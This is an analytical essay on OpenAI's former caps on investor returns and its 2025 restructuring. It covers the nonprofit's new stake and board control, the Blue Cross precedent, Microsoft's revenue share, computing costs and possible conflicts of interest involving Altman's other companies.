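A cap of $500 million has no effect, so Romeo is in the same position as Juliette. With a cap of $5 million, he receives the same amount whatever happens, so he will support the feature if he cares even slightly about society. With a cap of $50 million, he shares the loss if the feature fails but gains nothing if it succeeds, so he will oppose it unless he cares enough about society to give up $2.5 million on average.

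Weiss concludes that a very high cap is meaningless, while a lower one may make investors less willing to support measures that would help both the company and the public. The calculation is right for this feature, but it depends on the feature being a gamble. Many safety measures work more like insurance, because they have a moderate, certain cost and make a disaster less likely.

Suppose Alpha would sell for $140 million if all went well and $60 million after a serious accident, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A precaution would prevent the accident but leave the company worth $98 million for certain. Juliette, who has no cap, would oppose it on money alone, because her average payout would fall from $50 million to $49 million. Romeo, whose payout is capped at $50 million, would support it. Without the precaution he would receive either $50 million or $30 million, an average of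 $40 million, and with it he would receive $49 million.

Romeo would also oppose a reckless product launch with the same odds as Weiss's safety feature, and Juliette would support it. A cap close to what an investor expects to receive therefore makes the investor cautious about money, and whether that caution helps the public depends on the decision. It probably helps more often than Weiss's example suggests, at least in a lab where the main worry is moving too fast.

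The last column of the table extends Weiss's example to the nonprofit. With a cap of $50 million, the nonprofit receives nothing if Alpha sells for $100 million or less, but it takes Romeo's excess if the price is higher. It therefore has something to gain from a gamble and nothing to lose. OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim of this kind and also controlled the business. Its directors had a legal duty to the mission and most could not hold a stake, which should have restrained them. But if they considered the nonprofit's income at all, the caps gave them a reason to take risks that their investors would have avoided.

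Weiss also gives Romeo a veto, which OpenAI's investors did not have over ordinary safety decisions. An investor can still refuse to put in more money, which can be as effective as a veto if the lab always needs more. This power would matter most for an investor like Microsoft, which had reasons to invest more that went well beyond its capped stake.

### Did the caps limit anyone?

Weiss's objections do much less to weaken the case for a cap as a way to share wealth. If OpenAI had paid out more than all of its investors' targets, the nonprofit would have received the excess whether or not the caps had made anyone behave better. A high cap is still worth having for this purpose. It gives the nonprofit nothing in an ordinary success, but OpenAI thought its success might be extraordinary, and the nonprofit's claim was largest in that case.

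Investors also seem to have expected the caps to limit their returns. OpenAI wrote in December 2024 that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. It had just raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt if it did not restructure within two years. Weiss cites a Reuters report that removing the profit cap was one of the conditions. Investors probably would not have bargained over a cap they never expected to reach. Weiss acknowledges in a footnote that, if the reports are right, this pressure counts against the view that the caps were too high to matter.

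However, investors had other reasons to want ordinary shares. These are easier to value, sell and eventually list on a stock exchange than a capped claim with its own multiple and its own place in the order of payment. Some of the investors' impatience was probably with this complexity, and they might have complained even if every cap had been too high to limit their returns.

The prices are better evidence. When ordinary shares replaced the caps in October 2025, OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. Microsoft's cap had been $92 billion, or about $110 billion after one increase of 20 per cent. The market therefore valued the uncapped stake at more than Microsoft could then have received under the cap, even if OpenAI had paid it all at once. The Decoder reports that shares from seven years earlier had risen more than a hundredfold, which suggests the same for the earliest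 holders.

The increases would have weakened this limit. Two more would have raised Microsoft's cap to about $159 billion, more than its shares were worth in 2025, though the shares could also have kept rising. The 2025 caps were therefore low enough to cost investors money, but they might not have been if the board had waited a few years to pay anyone.

This fits with Microsoft's earlier behaviour. In 2019 Hood could reasonably dismiss a cap worth more than most public companies, because OpenAI was a long way from earning that much. By 2024 investors could see the cap approaching. But a lab makes many of its decisions about research, products and partners before its returns get near the cap, when its investors have the same reasons to want growth as investors in any other company.

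By the time the caps mattered to investors, OpenAI depended on those investors for money. According to GeekWire, a financing round led by SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, could go ahead only if OpenAI completed its restructuring by the end of 2025, and the restructuring needed Microsoft's approval. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and could have refused to give up the caps, but it would then have had to find the money elsewhere.

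## What did OpenAI's nonprofit receive when the caps were removed?

In October 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its claim to all the money left over after investors and employees had reached their caps. In exchange it received 26 per cent of the shares in the new company, OpenAI Group, and a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later if their price rises enough. It kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

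Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing if OpenAI succeeded moderately and most of the money if it succeeded enormously. Its shares now entitle it to about a quarter of the money in either case. Whether the exchange was fair depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns, which nobody knows, and on how high the caps were, which OpenAI has never published in full.

### A deadline, a plan and a reversal

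In October 2024, a group of investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion. They could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its move to a for-profit structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). A later round reportedly had similar terms, bringing the total investors could reclaim to $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

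OpenAI published its first plan in December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the company but have no special power over it. One of OpenAI's reasons for the change was that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission.

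Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was 9 per cent of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, or 19 per cent at the $157 billion valuation of its last round. In February Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), its lawyers called this a sham bid by a competitor. Musk was also bidding for control, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but after his public offer the board would have struggled to defend accepting $30 billion.

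In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, credited talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Taylor, *Evolving OpenAI’s structure*, 2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review a week after the 2024 funding round, and her office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

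The May announcement also confirmed that the caps would be removed. Obsolete predicted that investors would accept the nonprofit's control in exchange for their removal. By September, OpenAI was promising the nonprofit a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor, 2025, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*). The campaign group Public Citizen urged the attorneys general to reject even that offer in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*. The deal, which removed the caps and kept the nonprofit in control, closed on 28 October.

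| | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit's board | The company's own board | A company board that the nonprofit appoints |
| What directors put first | The mission | A balance of mission and other interests | The mission on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | A small capped stake and everything above the caps | Shares reportedly worth $30 billion | Shares worth $130 billion, plus a warrant |

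### Who got which shares

Microsoft received about 27 per cent of OpenAI Group. Employees, former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 per cent, according to OpenAI.

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, finds Microsoft's share suspicious. Microsoft held 32.5 per cent before the latest funding rounds. Mowshowitz reads this figure as excluding the nonprofit's rights, in which case giving the nonprofit 26 per cent should have cut Microsoft's share to about 24 per cent. He suspects that Microsoft insisted on a bigger share than the nonprofit's.

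A more innocent explanation is that the 32.5 per cent already allowed for the nonprofit's stake, so only the new investors' shares remain to be subtracted. OpenAI sold about 4 per cent of itself in the $6.6 billion round and about 13 per cent in a 2025 round that raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Those two sales would reduce 32.5 per cent to almost exactly 27 per cent.

### What Class N stock controls

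The foundation's power over the company comes from a separate class of shares called Class N, not from its 26 per cent. While it holds the Class N stock, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company also needs the foundation's written consent to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
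- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock, or most other new stock that votes on directors
- change its founding documents in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to react but no veto, so he would have to negotiate or go to court to block a change. The foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock. The notice rules do not explicitly cover that case, though it would probably count as a change of control.

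Not For Private Gain points out that other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, the others need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. If the foundation sold enough shares to cut its stake to 10 per cent, they would need only 74 per cent. Selling shares to pay for grants would therefore weaken the foundation's hold on the board somewhat, even if it kept all its Class N stock.

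On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that Mowshowitz quotes, warns that these protections depend heavily on what counts as safety. OpenAI could class pricing, partnerships, release dates and the division of computing power as ordinary business, where directors also weigh shareholders' interests.

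The nonprofit had more power before the caps were removed, when it managed the company directly and the mission came ahead of profit. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation normally only have to balance the two. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general in May that only significant shareholders can sue if directors neglect the public benefit, and that none had done so in any reported case. The agreements restored the mission's priority for safety decisions but not for others, such as lobbying.

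The nonprofit also lost its say over AGI. OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies, and Microsoft's licence did not cover them, so the board could have chosen not to sell AGI. According to Fortune, Microsoft can now use OpenAI's models until 2032, including any that reach AGI.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that it ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 counts against that claim, though his return within days is hardly reassuring. OpenAI can reply that its nonprofit's control is strong by the sector's standards. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI in *Musk v. Altman*, found that 92 of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of the charities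 he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit has over its business, according to Local News Matters.

### The old claim and the new one

A simple calculation shows when the shares are worth more than the claim they replaced. Suppose the business pays out a total of *V* over its lifetime and all the caps add up to *C*. The nonprofit would have received:

- under the caps, *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* is less than *C*
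- with 26 per cent of the shares, 0.26*V*.

The two are equal when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, which means *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74. So the nonprofit is better off with shares if OpenAI pays out less than about 1.35 times the total of the caps, and worse off if it pays out more. The formula leaves out the warrant, future share sales, the timing of payments and the nonprofit's own small capped stake. It also assumes OpenAI would earn the same under either structure.

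The value of *C* at the closing is not public. The exhibit in *Musk v. Altman* put the total at $275 billion, close to an earlier estimate of $272 billion by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine. But Microsoft's cap was due to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If every investor's cap had risen at that rate and OpenAI had paid investors nothing, the total would have passed $1 trillion with the eighth increase. The table therefore uses both $275 billion and $1 trillion.

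| Total paid out (*V*) | Old claim, caps of $1 trillion | Old claim, caps of $275 billion | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $225 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $1.08 trillion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With caps of $1 trillion, the nonprofit gains $130 billion from the exchange if OpenAI pays out $500 billion, breaks even if it pays out about $1.35 trillion, and loses $2.7 trillion if it pays out $5 trillion. With caps of $275 billion, the nonprofit breaks even at about $372 billion, so it loses in all three rows of the table.

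OpenAI's valuation is not enough to tell which row to use, because it is an average over many possible futures. Suppose OpenAI has a one in ten chance of paying out $5 trillion and otherwise pays out nothing, for an average of $500 billion. With caps of $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth $400 billion on average (a tenth of $4 trillion), while the shares would be worth $130 billion. If OpenAI were instead certain to pay out exactly $500 billion, its valuation would be the same, but the old claim would be worthless.

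Altman explained the decision to drop the caps in May 2025, writing that they made sense when one AGI developer looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. If competition holds profits down, an enormous payout is less likely and the nonprofit gave up less. Obsolete doubts Altman's explanation because investors had pushed to remove the caps. Both could be partly right, since competition may have made a huge payout less likely without ruling it out.

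### The warrant, dilution and early money

The warrant is supposed to return some of the upside the foundation lost. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation receives additional shares, and the number increases the further the price is above that level. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not said how many shares the foundation could receive.

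A tenfold rise in 15 years is about 17 per cent a year. If the company issued no new shares, its value would have to grow from $500 billion to $5 trillion. The warrant would therefore still be worth nothing in the last row of the table, although the old claim would already be trillions of dollars ahead.

If OpenAI is worth more than $5 trillion, the warrant's value depends on its undisclosed terms. Suppose the warrant let the foundation buy another 5 per cent of the company at ten times the 2025 price. If the company reached $6 trillion, the foundation would pay $250 billion for shares worth about $300 billion, a gain of $50 billion. If the caps had totalled $1 trillion, the foundation's old claim would then have paid $5 trillion, whereas its 26 per cent stake would be worth $1.56 trillion. A warrant would have to be far larger than this one to make up the difference.

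OpenAI also says that the stake and warrant position the foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary of OpenAI's success. That would be easy to achieve, because the foundation's stake starts only one percentage point below Microsoft's.

Not For Private Gain warns that a tenfold target gives the foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be safer for the public. The concern is fair, but by OpenAI's description the target depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, so a rushed product that raised the price for a while and then caused a disaster would earn the foundation nothing. The foundation also has less incentive to gamble than it did under the old arrangement, because it now has $130 billion in ordinary shares to lose.

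New share issues will reduce the foundation's percentage. If OpenAI Group issues new shares that make up a tenth of the enlarged company, the foundation's 26 per cent stake falls to 23.4 per cent. The stake does not lose value if the buyers pay a fair price, but the foundation gets a smaller part of any later growth. New investment also weakened the nonprofit's old claim, because the company had to pay each new investor's capped return first. Raising $10 billion with returns capped at ten times the investment would have put up to another $100 billion ahead of the nonprofit.

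Under the caps, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its first large payment. It can now sell shares, or borrow against them, while people are still working out how to make AI safe. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) says that the nonprofit has a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives", and announces an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and what OpenAI calls AI resilience. Earlier access to money is one of the best arguments for the exchange, because a charity that wants to prevent an AI disaster has much more use for $25 billion beforehand than for $4 trillion afterwards.

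### How the parties valued the stake

The nonprofit's $130 billion stake is 26 per cent of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, at which employees sold shares that month. To judge whether that was a fair price for the nonprofit's old claim, one also needs to know what the claim was worth. Working that out requires the full list of caps and a forecast of OpenAI's profits.

OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise her office. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the attorneys general had their own advisers confirm that the deal was fair to the nonprofit. But neither OpenAI nor the attorneys general published an independent valuation when they announced the deal, and Delaware's announcement gives no figure for what the nonprofit gave up.

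In California's agreement, the attorney general promised not to object to the deal, but he made no finding that it was fair. He relied on what OpenAI had told him, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. His promise also depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and he reserved all his rights. If the information turned out to be wrong, he would have grounds to reopen the matter.

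In *Musk v. Altman*, Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in both 2023 and 2025 without adequately evaluating what it got in return, Piedmont Exedra reports. When a lawyer for Microsoft asked him whether a lack of money had kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, Schizer replied that it could have had more. John Coates, a Harvard law professor and expert witness for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and said that some of his opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them.

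Coates's criticism is reasonable, but it applies to both sides of the public argument. Outsiders cannot do that analysis properly without knowing the caps and the advisers' assumptions. Microsoft's question is also beside the point, because a charity that sells an asset needs a fair price for it, even if the sale makes the charity rich.

### The precedent of Blue Cross of California

California had faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer, moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. It argued that it owed charity nothing extra because the parent was still a nonprofit. The state regulator initially let the arrangement stand, but consumer groups and legislators objected.

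In 1996 Blue Cross and WellPoint became a single for-profit company. The nonprofit's value, more than $3 billion in cash and shares, went to two new charities, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment. The HealthCare Foundation had to sell its WellPoint shares gradually and pass most of the proceeds to the Endowment.

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets valued and given to charities fully independent of the company, citing the health conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI replied that the comparison failed because its nonprofit was not converting, selling anything or giving up control. It added that the earlier cases relied on statutes about health facilities, which do not apply to an AI developer.

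OpenAI is right that those statutes do not bind it, and that Blue Cross's final step in 1996 differed from its restructuring. The restructuring looks more like Blue Cross's position in 1993, when a nonprofit parent controlled a for-profit business and owned shares in it. But OpenAI's nonprofit holds 26 per cent of the for-profit business, whereas Blue Cross kept about 80 per cent of WellPoint, and even then the state came to insist that all of its value belonged to charity.

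The precedent is most useful as a guide to method. The regulators had to value the nonprofit's entire interest, and WellPoint's shares already had a market price, which helped. A foundation that sells its shares and has its own board can also spend the money without worrying about how the spending affects the company. OpenAI's foundation has kept a power over the business that the California charities never had, but it gives up that independence by doing so. OpenAI did recruit some people with experience of the California model. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, sat on the commission that advised OpenAI's nonprofit in 2025, and Daniel Zingale, a former senior vice-president of the Endowment, convened it.

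### Was it a fair exchange?

Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks there is a plausible case for more than $500 billion. He leaves the full calculation to others, but he cites Levine's estimate that the caps totaled $272 billion and reports that OpenAI might go public at a valuation of $1 trillion. On those figures, the nonprofit's old claim to value above the caps would be worth $728 billion and its new stake $260 billion, a loss of $468 billion. But if the caps totaled $1 trillion, the old claim would be worth nothing at that valuation, and the nonprofit would be $260 billion better off.

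He has also argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A stake matches the nonprofit's old claim when it equals 1 − *C* ÷ *V*, where *C* is the total of the caps and *V* is the total OpenAI pays out. A half stake therefore matches the claim if *V* is twice *C*. With caps of $275 billion, that is $550 billion, a little more than OpenAI's valuation at the closing.

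If the caps were really that low, the critics' case does not depend on trillion-dollar forecasts. Investors could have received at most $275 billion, so a business worth $500 billion would have left at least $225 billion for the nonprofit, well above the $130 billion it got. Rising caps weaken this argument, though, because a claim that grows by 20 per cent a year can be worth more than its current face value. The $500 billion valuation was also probably higher because buyers expected the caps to be removed.

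Microsoft's Satya Nadella defended the deal, testifying that "if the pie became larger, obviously the nonprofit would benefit as well," according to eNCA's *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*. He told the jury that the partnership had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world.

OpenAI may have to pay out much more without the caps for the nonprofit to do as well as it would have with them. Suppose the caps total $1 trillion and OpenAI would have paid out $2 trillion under the old structure, leaving $1 trillion for the nonprofit. With 26 per cent of the shares, the nonprofit needs a total payout of about $3.85 trillion to receive the same amount. But if OpenAI would have fallen behind and paid out less than $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing from its old claim, so it is now better off even if OpenAI is only modestly successful.

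OpenAI says that falling behind was a serious risk. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that those who did had demanded that it change soon. The lawyers also noted that Google alone planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025. On this view, the nonprofit traded a large share of OpenAI's possible profits for a smaller share and a better chance that OpenAI would make them.

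Mowshowitz accepts that new investors may have needed uncapped shares, but asks why Microsoft and other earlier investors, who had already put in their money on capped terms, had to get them too. He also doubts that investors would have demanded refunds, since few who had bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would want their money back from a company worth $500 billion. Someone who invested $1 billion in October 2024 had shares worth roughly $3 billion a year later, before allowing for dilution.

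His point about refunds is convincing, but OpenAI also needed money that investors had not yet paid, and it could not restructure without Microsoft's approval. Microsoft had little reason to approve a deal that uncapped everyone's returns but its own. It made concessions, such as giving up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, but it also got a longer licence and a commitment from OpenAI to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. The nonprofit may have had to give up something for Microsoft's consent, but that does not show that it had to give up this much.

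The attorneys general can best defend the result by comparing it with OpenAI's first plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control of the business and held a stake reportedly worth $30 billion. It instead received a stake more than four times as valuable, the power to appoint the board and a safety committee that can stop a release. Bonta told Fortune that the concessions ensured that charitable assets would be used for their intended purpose. Going to court might have won the nonprofit more or left it with less.

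Not For Private Gain agrees that the outcome was much better than the first plan but says it still contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission. The group would be satisfied with the price only if the shares and warrant together came close to the expected value of the old claim, calculated from the forecasts OpenAI gives its investors. This is the right test, and others could apply it if OpenAI published the caps, the forecasts and the terms of the warrant. Mowshowitz says many media reports called the deal a win for the nonprofit only because they compared it with the first plan, and he is disappointed that the attorneys general accepted the price. He is happier with the control terms, which he says would matter more than the money if OpenAI honoured them in spirit.

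The exchange may also have changed the business's purpose. The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg argue in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that OpenAI's company used to exist mainly to carry out the mission, by developing AI in humanity's interest. They think it now works more like a source of income for a charity, as Carlsberg does for its foundation. A controversial military contract, for example, becomes easier to justify if the profits help pay for medical research.

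The company's official mission has not changed, but every rise in the share price now makes the foundation richer immediately. The caps also gave the nonprofit an interest in profits, but it was remote because investors had to receive hundreds of billions of dollars first.

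## Who is paid before the nonprofit is?

The OpenAI Foundation's shares give it a claim on what remains after OpenAI Group pays its suppliers, partners and staff. So far, nothing has been left. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports from audited accounts that OpenAI lost $20.92 billion on its operations in 2025. That year it incurred $17.2 billion in expenses to Microsoft, which is also one of its largest shareholders.

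Neither the nondistribution constraint nor a return cap limits a fair payment to a supplier, however large. Both rules apply to an owner's share of the profit, and a supplier's bill reduces the profit before anyone divides it.

### One hundred dollars of sales

A hypothetical lab owes a partner 20 per cent of its sales. The partner owns 27 per cent of the lab's shares and a nonprofit owns 26 per cent, the same stakes that Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation held in OpenAI after its 2025 restructuring. The table shows where $100 of sales would go in a bad year and a good one.

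| $ | Loss-making year | Profitable year |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 100 |
| Revenue share (20%) | 20 | 20 |
| Compute for customers | 40 | 25 |
| Compute for research | 80 | 20 |
| Staff and other costs | 60 | 20 |
| **Profit or loss** | **−100** | **15** |
| Nonprofit's 26% of the profit | 0 | 3.90 |

Because the partner's payment under the contract depends only on sales, the lab has to pay it $20 of investors' money in the bad year, even though the lab loses $100. A partner entitled to 20 per cent of the profit would have received nothing.

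In the good year, the partner collects the same $20, and its shares also entitle it to about $4 of the profit. The nonprofit has almost as many shares but no revenue share, so it is entitled to $3.90. Without the revenue share, the profit would be $35 and the nonprofit's part $9.10.

OpenAI's actual figures for 2025 were worse than the bad year in the table. For every $100 of sales, it spent $57 on delivering its products, $147 on research and development, $44 on sales and marketing and $12 on administration, a total of $260. Its expenses to Microsoft alone came to $132 for every $100 of sales, though OpenAI covered some of this with computing credits that Microsoft had provided.

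A revenue share also raises the price a lab must charge to break even. If a partner takes 20% of revenue, that price is always a quarter more than the cost. A lab that spends $80 to run a model for a school has to charge $100, because $20 goes to the partner. The lab could give the service away and owe the partner nothing, but it would have to find the whole $80 elsewhere.

### Microsoft's share of sales

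OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue from product sales, including sales on rival clouds such as Amazon's, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*. On all of OpenAI's 2025 sales, that would be about $2.6 billion. Microsoft and OpenAI said in an earlier joint statement that the arrangement had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers, so OpenAI can't avoid the payments by moving customers to another cloud.

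Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, its payments to Microsoft would have continued until a panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. The two companies dropped that condition in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the payments would run through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models became non-exclusive. In return, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of what it earns from selling OpenAI's technology. OpenAI probably gave up little, because Microsoft's payments to it in 2025 totalled $303 million.

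Neither company published the cap. Outlook Business, citing The Information, puts it at $38 billion in total. One of The Irish Times' sources thought the limit was annual, but that seems inconsistent with OpenAI's phrase "total cap".

At 20 per cent, OpenAI would reach the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. It expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, on which it would owe $28 billion. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would reach it after another $50 billion of revenue in 2028, well before the agreement ends, and would keep all its later revenue. If its revenue grows more slowly, it will pay for longer and may never reach the cap.

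The nonprofit will probably be better off under the new terms than under the AGI condition, unless the panel would have verified AGI before OpenAI had paid the full $38 billion. The AGI condition sounds better for the mission because OpenAI's success would have ended the payments, but the companies could have argued for years about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Anyone with the accounts can check whether it has paid $38 billion. OpenAI no longer has a financial reason to declare AGI early, nor does Microsoft have one to deny it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times that it had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

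### The compute bill

OpenAI pays Microsoft far more for computing power. Microsoft (2026) recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year. The year's revenue was about twice the $11.9 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019. Not all of this revenue is profit, because Microsoft has to build and power data centres to earn it, but Microsoft can recover its investment this way even if OpenAI never pays a dividend.

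OpenAI's computing bill will grow. The $250 billion of Azure services it agreed to buy in October 2025 would last more than ten years at the 2026 rate, and it has other suppliers. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) reports that the company's confidential filing for a stock-market listing shows $665 billion of spending commitments. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives the same figure but describes it as OpenAI's February forecast of spending on training and running models through 2030, so some of the $665 billion may be planned spending and not a binding obligation.

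Very little of this appears on OpenAI's balance sheet, because the company mostly rents its computing power. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI had no debt and was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment. A lab pays rent out of revenue before it makes any profit, and if it has reserved chips, it usually owes the rent even when it has nothing to sell. This also affects the foundation's control over OpenAI. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but OpenAI would still have to pay for the chips it had reserved for the new model, unless its contracts let it postpone purchases. Halting a release therefore becomes more expensive as these commitments grow.

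Many of OpenAI's suppliers also own part of it. In the first quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of its spending went to investors and others with close ties to the company ("related parties"). That quarter, it also paid for $488 million of computing power with its own shares. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese article, takes these figures from The Information's account of a filing.

The foundation loses nothing if OpenAI pays its owners a fair price for what they supply, but an owner that is also a supplier would gain from overcharging. If Microsoft overcharged OpenAI by $100, it would collect $100 as a supplier and lose about $25 as a shareholder. The foundation would lose about $26 and collect nothing. These figures are not evidence that Microsoft has overcharged, but the foundation has more reason than Microsoft to check the prices.

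### Pay in shares

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, which uses no cash but dilutes the foundation's 26 per cent stake, as selling shares to investors does. If each year's new staff shares made up 2 per cent of the enlarged company, the stake would fall to about 23.5 per cent after five years. It is also harder to tell whether the company got fair value for these shares than for shares sold to investors, because employees provide work instead of money.

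Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 was $8 billion, excluding non-cash costs such as stock pay and Microsoft's computing credits. Those non-cash costs therefore came to about $13 billion, almost as much as OpenAI's revenue.

OpenAI employees can sell their shares for cash before the company makes a profit. In February 2024 Thrive Capital agreed to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The nonprofit had no ordinary shares to sell until the restructuring.

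### Companies that insiders own

An executive can also profit from a lab through another company that does business with it. Weiss points out that a return cap does not cover such gains. They are also possible when the lab has ordinary shares. The rule against private inurement allows these deals if the terms are fair.

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly and received a $66,000 salary in 2024, according to *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint. But he had stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to a *Musk v. Altman* trial document described in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. These included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works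 on ageing. His stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, was worth $3.2 million.

OpenAI's dealings with Helion raise the hardest questions. Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with the company and vouched that it was a good deal. When Helion and OpenAI signed an energy agreement in 2024, he was "recused from it on both sides". He later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. OpenAI refused. But it did sign a deal for the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, which Helion cited in talks with other investors, Mint reports.

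Altman rejects the claims of self-dealing, and OpenAI's refusal to invest shows that the company could turn him down. The electricity contract is harder to judge. It may cost OpenAI little until Helion produces power, but it can immediately raise the value of Helion and therefore of Altman's stake.

Recusal keeps an executive out of the decision but does not stop them from proposing the deal, and employees still know whose company they are assessing. Some employees avoided an internal discussion of the Helion investment because they worried their messages might end up in court. After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's new board created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but never disclosed the details. In May 2026 ten Republican state attorneys general asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents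 before it listed its shares. A congressional committee had already asked Altman how OpenAI prevents conflicts of interest.

### Losses and lenders

A company can also postpone payouts by spending everything it earns, and OpenAI is spending much more than that. It expects to use $45 billion more cash than it brings in during 2026, about 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). An OpenAI presentation from July put the total shortfall for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. In February, OpenAI had forecast that 2030 would be the first year it brought in more cash than it used, with a surplus of $39 billion. At $39 billion a year, it would need about seven more years to recover the $278 billion.

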